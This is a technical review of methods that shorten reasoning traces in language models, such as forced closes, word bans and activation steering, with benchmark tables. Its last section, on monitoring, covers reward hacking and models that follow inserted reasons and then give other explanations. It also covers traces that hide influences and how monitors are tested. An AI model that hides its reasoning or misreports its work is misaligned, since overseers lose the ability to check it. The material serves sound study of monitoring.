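A high limit can save many tokens while affecting few questions. Suppose four traces would run to 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 31,000 tokens. A limit of 8,000 would shorten only the last one but reduce the total by 58%. Limits below the typical length of a trace are riskier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test based on a cooperative game, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 59.7% of episodes with unlimited reasoning, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 20.4% with no reasoning. With the cap, the model could reason enough to act more often than it did with no reasoning, but it also made more wrong moves.

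The overall output limit has to leave room for the answer. It should be at least

overall limit = reasoning limit + closing text + longest expected answer

A reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen's 24-token closing text and up to 2,048 tokens for the answer add up to 6,168 tokens. Answers that are programs can need much more than 2,048. If the total limit is too small, there can be no room left for an answer, as in Verma's test. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B with a total limit of 256 tokens scored 18.0% on GSM8K with reasoning and 87.5% without, mainly because 98.6% of its attempts with reasoning ran out of tokens.

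A program can look for continued reasoning by searching the answers for thinking markers and words such as "wait", as in the audit. It should run the same search on answers that follow a natural end of the trace, because only the difference between the two rates is due to the forced close. Answer length is a second check. If answers are much longer after a forced close, the model is probably finishing its reasoning in them.

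If this happens often, the operator can raise the limit or wait for the end of a paragraph before inserting the closing text. Starting the answer with "Final Answer:" limits further reasoning, but it also prevents the model from completing an unfinished solution. Lei and colleagues saw accuracy collapse with a similar opening when the model had done no reasoning beforehand, so this opening needs its own accuracy test.

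## Shortening reasoning without inserting text

A forced close can cut off the reasoning mid-step, and repeated hints add text to the trace that the model didn't write. Whoever runs the model can avoid both problems by changing how it generates text. Some methods change the probability of each possible next token. Others change the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and that the model uses to derive those probabilities.

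### Steering towards a budget

In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that favors tokens likely to let the reasoning finish within a chosen budget. It uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new information. Here the new information is that the trace has to end within the budget:

P(next token | trace ends within budget) ∝ P(next token) × P(trace ends within budget | next token)

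Every term also depends on the question and the trace so far. ∝ means "proportional to", so the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model in the robe example has just worked out that the total is 3 and is about to start a new paragraph. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "Wait", 0.3 to "So" and 0.1 to everything else. If the chance of finishing within the budget is 0.2 after "Wait", 0.8 after "So" and 0.4 after anything else, the products are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, which makes "So" twice as likely as "Wait". With a much larger budget, the chance of finishing would be high after any of these words, and the probabilities would barely change.

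To estimate that chance, Li and colleagues train a small predictor, which works alongside the model:

1. The model computes its usual probability for every possible next token.
2. The predictor reads the hidden states of the last token from all layers. For each possible next token, it outputs two numbers that define a gamma distribution, a curve showing how likely each remaining length is. (The curve describes the logarithm of the length, because lengths vary so widely.)
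3. From each curve, the program calculates the chance that the remaining reasoning fits in what is left of the budget.
4. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each token, rescales them and picks the next token.

The program does this only at the start of a paragraph, where the model is usually least certain what to write next. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this added 0.6% to total latency.

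Training the predictor took 15 hours on eight H100 chips (about $480 at $4 per chip-hour) for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and 35 hours (about $1,120) for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The training data were mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, but the predictor also worked on Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning has a similar style.

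The table compares Budget Guidance with budget forcing, the method from *s1* that forces reasoning to end at a fixed length. The two are compared at similar average lengths. Each cell gives accuracy and mean trace length in tokens. TableBench tests numerical reasoning about tables.

| Model and benchmark | Full reasoning | Budget forcing | Budget Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 96.2%, 4,613 | 90.2%, 2,545 | 93.0%, 2,062 |
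| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 91.6%, 8,740 | 77.1%, 3,807 | 80.7%, 3,869 |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 71.7%, 9,424 | 61.6%, 3,712 | 65.6%, 3,639 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | 73.3%, 13,660 | 43.3%, 4,010 | 50.0%, 3,981 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 49.1%, 5,838 | 39.9%, 1,895 | 49.0%, 1,704 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 37.0%, 906 | 22.4%, 379 | 26.7%, 381 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 26.9%, 3,509 | 28.8%, 1,135 | 29.4%, 1,138 |

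Budget Guidance scored higher than budget forcing in every row, and in all 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks. Because the model answered each question only once, this consistency is better evidence than any single gap. For example, the 6.7-point lead on AIME24 is a difference of two questions out of 30.

Saving this many tokens still reduces accuracy a lot on hard problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 6 points on OlympiadBench with traces 61% shorter, and 23 points on AIME24 with traces 71% shorter.

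The baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. In one printed example, budget forcing stopped the trace mid-number and inserted "Final Answer:", which left the model no room to finish its calculation. Qwen's own closing sentence might have worked better. The token counts also exclude the answers, and some of the reasoning missing from the traces may have moved there.

The budget is a target that the model can exceed. On MATH-500, the median trace length was close to the budget, and up to a quarter of the traces exceeded it. An operator who needs a guaranteed limit still has to add a forced close. But the model does seem to plan its reasoning differently depending on the budget. On a problem about the asymptotes of a function, a budget of 300 tokens produced a direct solution of 260 tokens, while a budget of 600 produced 602 tokens, including a "Hmm" and a final double check.

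### Banning words

A simpler way to change the probabilities is to forbid the words that usually start another check. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, call this method NoWait. They made 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and collected the words that most often marked a change of direction. The published list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively", "check", "maybe" and "again".

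The program then searches the model's vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words and lowers its score so far that the model almost never picks it. A person has to check the list of tokens, because the search also finds unrelated words. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Ohio", which contains "oh". Without this check, the program could also ban "know", "many" and "distribution", which contain "now", "any" and "but".

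In the next table, each cell gives accuracy without and with the ban, then the change in tokens, averaged over five runs.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME24 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, −30% | 73.3% → 71.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 68.0%, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, −29% | 70.0% → 69.3%, −26% | 59.3% → 62.7%, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, −13% | 81.3% → 83.3%, −16% | 66.7% → 64.4%, −14% |

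With 150 answers per method, the standard error on AIME is about 5 points, so the accuracy changes there could all be due to chance. The reductions in reasoning length are more reliable and about as large on AIME as on the easier AMC problems. Hints and general requests for brevity usually shorten reasoning much less on AIME. Banning specific words may remove repeated checks that those requests leave in place.

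The ban reduced accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about pictures, lost 1.8 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks while using 40 to 51% fewer tokens. On EMMA-mini, where the model was least accurate to begin with, its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.50%, a loss of about a fifth of its correct answers. A larger visual model, QvQ-72B-Preview, lost 4 points on the same test.

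The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, also lost accuracy, by more than 5 points on AIME24 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models learned to reason by imitating a larger model's traces, and Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the familiar words disrupts the structure they learned. Being smaller than Qwen3-32B is unlikely to explain the losses on its own, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus also has 14 billion parameters and its accuracy held up. The paper's headline results are therefore too optimistic for anyone running these smaller Qwen3 models.

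A less strict ban blocks "wait" only when its probability falls below a threshold. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that checks that only confirm earlier work tend to start with a lower-probability word than other checks do. Thresholds of 0.3 or less mostly left the other checks in place. The method shortened outputs by 18.7% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 8.4% on Qwen3-32B, with nearly the same accuracy.

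### Adding a direction to the hidden states

Activation steering works on the hidden states instead of the words. If the hidden states of concise reasoning differ from those of verbose reasoning in a consistent way, adding that difference while the model generates should make its reasoning more concise. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) calculate the difference from 50 questions. For each one, they pair the model's own trace with a short, mostly mathematical solution by GPT-4o. They run both through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

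v = average of (concise hidden state − verbose hidden state)

During generation, the program adds the vector to the hidden state of every new token at that layer:

new hidden state = hidden state + γ × v

The strength coefficient γ controls how far the state moves. A value that is too small has little effect, and one that is too large can make the model produce incoherent text.

Azizi and colleagues set γ by limiting how far the model's output probabilities may shift. They measure the shift with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, and aim to keep it at or below 0.001. When the model's scores respond in proportion to the added vector, the limit is

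γ ≤ 2√0.001 / a ≈ 0.063 / a

where a is how much the scores change per unit of strength. The full formula lowers the limit further when the response isn't proportional. In a test of different strengths on MATH-500, the value it chose was close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

This limit is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The value of a is a median over 50 hidden states, so the shift can exceed 0.001 wherever the model responds more strongly than usual. The limit also applies to each token separately, and small shifts can add up over thousands of tokens.

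This method, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), reduced R1-Qwen-7B's token count on MATH-500 from 3,984 to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. The 50 calibration questions came from the benchmark itself, but a steering vector from GSM8K worked nearly as well, with 88.8% accuracy and 1,631 tokens. The paper also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500, but its token count fell by only a third, which would account for a speedup of about 1.5 times.

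Azizi and colleagues tested only GSM8K and MATH-500, so their results don't show how ASC affects accuracy on harder problems. Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for steps of at most five words, saved nearly as many tokens. With it, the same model used 1,852 tokens on MATH-500, with 88.2% accuracy, and 550 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 536 for ASC.

An operator can build the vector from the model's own successful reasoning instead of taking concise examples from another model. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question and found that the shortest correct trace was often less than half as long as the longest.

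### A shift that depends on the hidden state

A fixed vector moves every hidden state in the same direction, even one that is already close to concise reasoning. FlowSteer, from *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* by Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), calculates a different shift for each state. It uses flow matching, a technique best known from image generation, to train a small network to predict which way a hidden state should move at each point on the path from verbose to concise reasoning. FlowSteer then follows these predictions in small steps and replaces the original state with the endpoint.

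The researchers trained the network on traces from 1,000 to 3,600 mathematics questions, which took less than a day on one GPU even for a 32-billion-parameter model. They compared FlowSteer with SEAL, which also acts at every paragraph break, but by adding a fixed vector. That vector is computed from the difference between paragraphs that carry out a step and paragraphs that check earlier work or switch approach. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench, R1-Qwen-7B scored 74.5% with 4,181 tokens under FlowSteer, 73.1% with 4,605 tokens under SEAL, and 68.5% with 5,327 tokens under neither method.

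The reported gain over the unmodified model is probably overstated. Each model answered every question once, always picking the most probable token, with a limit of 15,000 tokens on AIME24 and 10,000 elsewhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 13,807 tokens on AIME24 and scored 6.7%, so many of its traces must have hit the limit. Any method that shortens the reasoning would look good in that test. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for both FlowSteer and SEAL and reported the best for each. That makes the comparison between them fairer, but an operator should expect less from either method on new questions.

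The extra network takes time too. On QwQ-32B, FlowSteer used 3% fewer tokens than SEAL but took 190 seconds per answer instead of 185.

### A direction from edited explanations

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) instead derives the vector from edited explanations of hidden states. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of trained models in which one writes a short explanation of a hidden state and the other reconstructs the state from that explanation. The explanation usually ends with a prediction of what the reasoning model will write next. Vitenko took 35 points in one trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start a check, and replaced that prediction with one about continuing the derivation. The difference between the states reconstructed from the original and edited explanations, averaged over the 35 points, gives the vector's direction. During generation, the program adds the vector at paragraph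 breaks, starting after 256 tokens.

On the full GSM8K test, VERS reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On 128 competition problems, it reduced token use by 14.1% and accuracy by 7.0 points. A random vector of the same magnitude made outputs longer or left their length unchanged, so the savings depend on the vector's direction. Vitenko did not test whether the explanations are necessary. Training the autoencoder also takes hundreds of thousands of examples.

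Larger models also lost accuracy on hard questions. Vitenko translated the direction for Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. It saved 30 to 35% of tokens on ordinary competition mathematics with little loss of accuracy, but all three models lost 3 to 6 points on the 128 harder problems.

This is probably because the vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. A direction built only from unnecessary checks was almost identical to one built from checks that corrected a mistake. Vitenko also trained a simple detector that predicted fairly well when a useful check was about to start. Turning the steering off at those moments saved 20.1% of tokens, while turning it off at the same share of paragraph breaks, chosen at random, saved 29.5% with no worse accuracy.

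Steering still has an advantage over stopping. On 387 questions, mostly hard ones from GSM8K, Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B reason until four trial answers in a row agreed, then tried different ways of continuing from the same text. Ending the reasoning there lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with normal reasoning. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75%, from 2,388 tokens to 588, and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7).

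### Learned vectors in place of written reasoning

In *TIV* (AAAI 2026), Cao, Shi and colleagues try to replace some of the written reasoning with vectors. Attention combines information from earlier tokens into one vector, which is a weighted sum of a part from the question and a part from the reasoning trace. They argue that a program could, in principle, add the trace's part directly, so the model wouldn't have to write the trace.

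The part that comes from a real trace is different for every question because it contains the intermediate results. TIV instead learns one vector per layer and adds the same vectors for every question. These vectors can steer the model toward a way of reasoning, but they can't contain the intermediate results for a particular question, such as the number of bolts in a robe.

The results fit that interpretation, because the model still writes many tokens. On MATH-500, TIV reduced R1-Qwen-7B's average length from 3,886 tokens to 1,314 and its accuracy from 91.2% to 88.6%. On AIME24, it reduced the average length from 13,187 tokens to 6,057 and accuracy from 52.9% to 48.5%.

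TIV also changes the model's weights through reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems, with a reward for short correct answers. To separate the two effects, Cao and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the vectors. On MATH-500, it used 1,553 tokens, compared with 1,283 with the vectors and 4,972 before training. The training alone therefore produced 93% of the reduction, so TIV should be judged mainly as a way of retraining a model. Accuracy was 2 points lower without the vectors on MATH-500 and 5 points lower on AIME24, so the vectors may help the model stay accurate.

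### The methods on the same questions

Savings from different papers are hard to compare because the models, limits and questions differ. Vitenko ran several methods on the same 400 competition problems with Qwen3-1.7B, taking four answers per question. The unmodified model scored 91.4% with 5,520 tokens. The token count for DEER, the early-stopping method, includes its trial answers.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change in points |
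|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| Word ban at paragraph starts only | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |

Every method in the table lowered accuracy, and the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The ban that applied everywhere lowered accuracy the most, which agrees with NoWait's poor results on the smaller Qwen3 models. Limiting the ban to the start of a paragraph halved the accuracy loss and kept most of the reduction in reasoning length.

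In a separate test on MATH-500, a prompt asking for a concise solution shortened the reasoning by 23.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while VERS shortened it by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Prompting therefore trades accuracy for length about as well as most of these methods, and it needs no special access to the model.

Vitenko didn't test inserted hints, but Tang and colleagues tested a written hint on the same model. On GSM8K, the hint cut tokens by 50% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, doing about as well as VERS. Their AIME24 results are too noisy to show whether hints are safer than steering on hard problems.

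### Access, preparation and control

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | What the operator can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Text of the trace | None for a written hint | Wording, timing and position |
| NoWait | Token scores | A word list checked by hand | Which words, and where |
| Budget Guidance | Token scores and hidden states | 15 to 35 hours on eight H100s | A number of tokens |
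| ASC | Hidden states | 50 pairs of traces | Strength |
| FlowSteer | Hidden states | Up to a day on one GPU | Strength |
| VERS | Hidden states | A trained autoencoder | Strength and starting point |
| TIV | Weights and hidden states | Reinforcement learning | Nothing after training |

Inserted text needs the least access to the model. A word ban needs a server that lets the operator change token scores. Trained hint embeddings need a server that accepts vectors as input, but they don't require changes to the model's internal calculations. The other methods need code that runs inside the model at each step. Azizi and colleagues describe their method as suitable for closed models too, but only the company running such a model could add the vector their method uses.

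None of the alternatives makes the model reprocess text during normal generation, because they act before or while the model produces each token. If the server discards its cache and has to reprocess a steered trace, it should add the vectors at the same places, though omitting them may have little effect. When Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again without the vector, the probabilities of 99.1% of the tokens that didn't directly follow a steered break changed by less than 20%.

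Budget Guidance offers the finest control over length, because the operator specifies the target length directly. Steering strength can be set to any value, but that value doesn't correspond to a particular length. Doubling the strength of VERS raised the saving only from 29.8% to 32.2% and nearly doubled the accuracy loss. Inserting text controls length less precisely than either, but it is the only method here that can give the model specific information, such as how many tokens remain or which result it has already checked.

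An inserted hint appears in the saved trace, where a program can find it, but a word ban or steering vector does not. A trace with no "wait" in it can therefore look as if the model had no doubts. On one problem about the area of an ellipse, Qwen3-1.7B continued to check its answer under Vitenko's word ban, but in Chinese. A count of English doubt words would have wrongly suggested that the checking had stopped. An operator who uses a ban or steering vector should save the word list, or the vector and its strength, with each output, because nobody can recover them from the text.

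## What inserted text does to the trace as a record for reviewers

People also read reasoning traces to check how a model behaved. A reviewer might look for the step where a calculation went wrong, or signs that a coding agent changed a test instead of fixing the program. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors traces to catch reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and other misbehavior, including in agents it uses internally.

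Inserted guidance adds text to the trace that the model didn't write, and it usually leaves reviewers with less text to read.

### Reasons the model did not write

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that inserted reasoning changed models' answers, and also tested whether the models would acknowledge its influence. The questions asked for ranked lists in which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers added to the trace a first-person reason for leaving that item out. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme reason was a hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing, and another model judged whether the reply acknowledged the inserted reason.

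| Model | Item named, no insertion | Item named, plausible reason | Item named, extreme reason | Plausible reason admitted | Extreme reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually followed the inserted reason and then gave a different explanation, such as a diversity of fields. On average, they disclosed the extreme reason 8% of the time and the plausible one 40%.

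The true rates may be somewhat higher, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the reported rates may include lists that still named the item, where the model had nothing to admit. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only when the item had disappeared, but it counts 30,000 follow-ups, one for every insertion.

In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the model's explanation depended on where the researchers put the text. When they added the extreme reason to the user's prompt, the model left Lincoln off a list of presidents, and its explanation cited the user's instruction. When they put the same words in the trace, the output described the omission as the model's own decision and later gave an unrelated historical reason. The inserted text included the phrase "my own decision", so its wording may have contributed to the second result.

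These results show that asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether an insertion affected its answer. The saved trace is better evidence if it still contains the insertion. The results don't show that hints bias answers, because a request for brevity gives the model no reason to prefer one answer over another.

### How models react to an interruption

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested less targeted changes on nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, changed the text there and sampled eight continuations.

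The seven changes included a correct step from another model, a false mathematical fact, random characters and an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

Recovery could take many extra tokens. The table shows the average change in trace length, excluding the inserted text, for three of the seven changes.

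| Model | Correct step from another model | Wikipedia paragraph | Trace so far paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0% | +124% | −60% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | +1% | +54% | −62% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | +5% | +159% | −35% |
| R1-Llama-8B | +5% | +57% | −61% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +158% | +238% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +53% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +167% | −44% |
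| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +625% | +331% |

The Wikipedia paragraph was unrelated to the problem, yet inserting it lengthened every model's reasoning by more than 50%. Phi's traces grew about fivefold or more whatever text was inserted, which suggests that restarting the trace caused much of the increase. Because the researchers compared these traces only with the original, they can't separate the effect of the restart from the effect of the text.

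The models often reacted to a change with doubt. One wrote "Wait, hold on" after the Wikipedia paragraph, noted that the paragraph was about slavery, and returned to its two-digit number. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Another model rewrote the trace up to the cut, keeping its content but removing many of the hesitations. Only 7% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt, as did 8% of the sentences the original model wrote when it continued. Von Recum and colleagues describe the traces as about 60% shorter for most models, although their table shows a reduction that large for only three of the nine. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change.

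A hint such as "make answer concise!" can therefore change the reasoning even if its content is neutral. The model may use tokens reacting to it, as it did with the Wikipedia paragraph. It may also adopt a terser, more confident style, as it did after paraphrasing. That style would save tokens but could remove the expressions of doubt that help a reviewer find a weak step. Von Recum and colleagues didn't test requests for brevity, so it is unknown how often hints have either effect.

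### Whether shorter traces are harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor (a person or another model) can predict properties of a model's behavior. Its 13 evaluations cover questions such as whether the model used a planted clue or cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace were much more effective than those that read only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

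OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". In separate work, OpenAI found that models had less control over the content of their traces when they reasoned for longer. Cutting the reasoning short might therefore make it easier for a model to hide something, though neither study tested that.

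Longer reasoning doesn't make every model's trace a more complete record. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a user's preferences and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high made the traces about six times as long, and the share of answers that followed the preference without such a record fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, improved in only one of four conditions. Their traces grew much less, by at most 1.5 and 2.7 times respectively. Gema and colleagues also warn that a longer trace gives the automated judge more chances to find a sentence that counts as a record of the decision.

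All of these comparisons vary how much a model reasons by default. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. A monitor then read the traces for signs that something in the prompt had influenced the answer. The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if it catches most of the influenced answers and raises few false alarms.

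When the influence was the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarizing the user's profile. On medical questions, the influence was a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues favored it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but training with the smallest budget, 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

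With that budget, when Qwen3-8B followed the suggestion, the monitor judged that its trace had ignored the suggestion in 40% of answers, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B often still mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with the model's own medical argument. Such a trace looks complete, so a reviewer has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

The loss depended on how much shorter the trace was than the same model's usual one, not on its length in tokens. One trained version of Olmo3-7B scored 0.49, while a version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with shorter traces. A minimum trace length would therefore be a poor safeguard.

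In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which cut its average GPQA-Diamond trace from 71 sentences to 24. They scored whether each trace contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score fell only from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and it fell less on AIME and general-knowledge questions.

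That small drop suggests that much of the missing text was repetition, but some of it probably mattered. In another test, Anwar and colleagues added the trace back piece by piece and recorded which pieces changed the probability of its final answer. If training had removed only repetition, those pieces should have made up a larger share of the shorter traces, but their share was about the same (26% compared with 29%).

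Leaving steps out doesn't always make a trace harder to check. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, which a reader who knows this can still follow. *Concise-9B* found that more than half of a model's thinking came after its answer had settled, which also suggests that a trace can lose a lot of text and keep its main argument. A trace is more likely to become harder to check when the missing step is the reason for choosing one answer over another. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), which introduces a compression method, warns that removing context or intermediate steps can make reasoning harder to audit.

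As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether inserted brevity hints make traces harder to monitor. The training results are the closest evidence, but training, unlike a hint, changes the model's weights. The strongest combination of hint and prompt cut Qwen3-4B's output by 58% on science questions, which is close enough to the heavier compression in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests that the effect is worth measuring.

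With a forced close, the reviewer usually loses only the end of the trace. This can still matter because the audit of early-stopping methods found that the reasoning left in the trace usually justified the answer less well.

### Logging and labeling insertions

The operator should save the full trace, including every insertion, even if users see a cleaned version. Each insertion needs its own entry with:

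- the exact text, or the embedding file and weight for a trained hint, which has no readable wording;
- its position in the finished trace;
- the number of tokens the model had generated when the program inserted it;
- the reason for the insertion, such as a schedule, a repetition detector or a token limit.

ConciseHint often inserts a hint before text the model has already written, sometimes more than 300 tokens of it. A reviewer who sees the hint's position but not the token count could mistake that text for the model's response to the hint.

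Closing texts need labels most, because some of them imitate the model's voice. A reviewer who didn't know that Qwen's sentence about limited time was inserted could conclude that the user had set a deadline, or that the model had decided to stop checking. With Seed-OSS, a reviewer could mistake budget reminders that the model wrote itself for inserted text.

The labels belong in the log or the review screen, because putting them in the text the model reads would be another insertion. An automated monitor also needs the labels, since without them it could mistake repeated hints for user instructions or for text the model generated to cut its own reasoning short.

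### Comparing what reviewers catch

Reviewers need unmodified traces from the same model to see what a hint has removed. The operator can run a random 5% of questions twice, once with hints and once without. If hints save 40% of the tokens, this adds about 8% to token use. The operator should keep sampling after launch, since a change of model or prompt can alter the hints' effect.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for a quick check, in which a capable model rates how readable and complete a trace is. Anwar and colleagues used the same two criteria. A high rating doesn't prove that a reviewer would notice a hidden influence, so the operator also needs cases where the right finding is known.

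Guan and colleagues have released most of their test questions and the scoring code. For each question in the planted-influence tests, they sample 30 answers with the influence and 30 without. They use 18 from each set to check that the influence changes the answer, and the other 12 from each set to score the monitor. Using the same answers for both steps would favor questions where the influence looked strong by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer using this procedure.

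An operator can run the whole test twice, once with brevity hints and once without. The reviewers should see the two kinds of trace in random order, with the inserted text removed so that it doesn't reveal the condition. The results should include false alarms as well as missed cases. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 75% takes about 250 influenced answers in each condition, so a few dozen traces can show only a large fall.

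Hints may also change how often the model gives in to the influence. A measure from Gema and colleagues combines both effects:

hidden influence = share of answers that follow the influence × (1 − share of those whose trace admits it)

If half the answers follow the influence and 80% of their traces mention it, 10% of all answers have a hidden influence. If inserted hints lower that 80% to 60% and nothing else changes, the hidden share doubles to 20%.

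A reviewer who is unsure about a short trace can learn more by asking the model a follow-up question. In preliminary tests, OpenAI kept the original trace in the context and asked models whether they had used a clue or done something suspicious. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, so the reviewer should also read the reasoning behind that answer. The operator should turn off brevity hints for the follow-up question and check that the software hasn't removed the original trace from the context.
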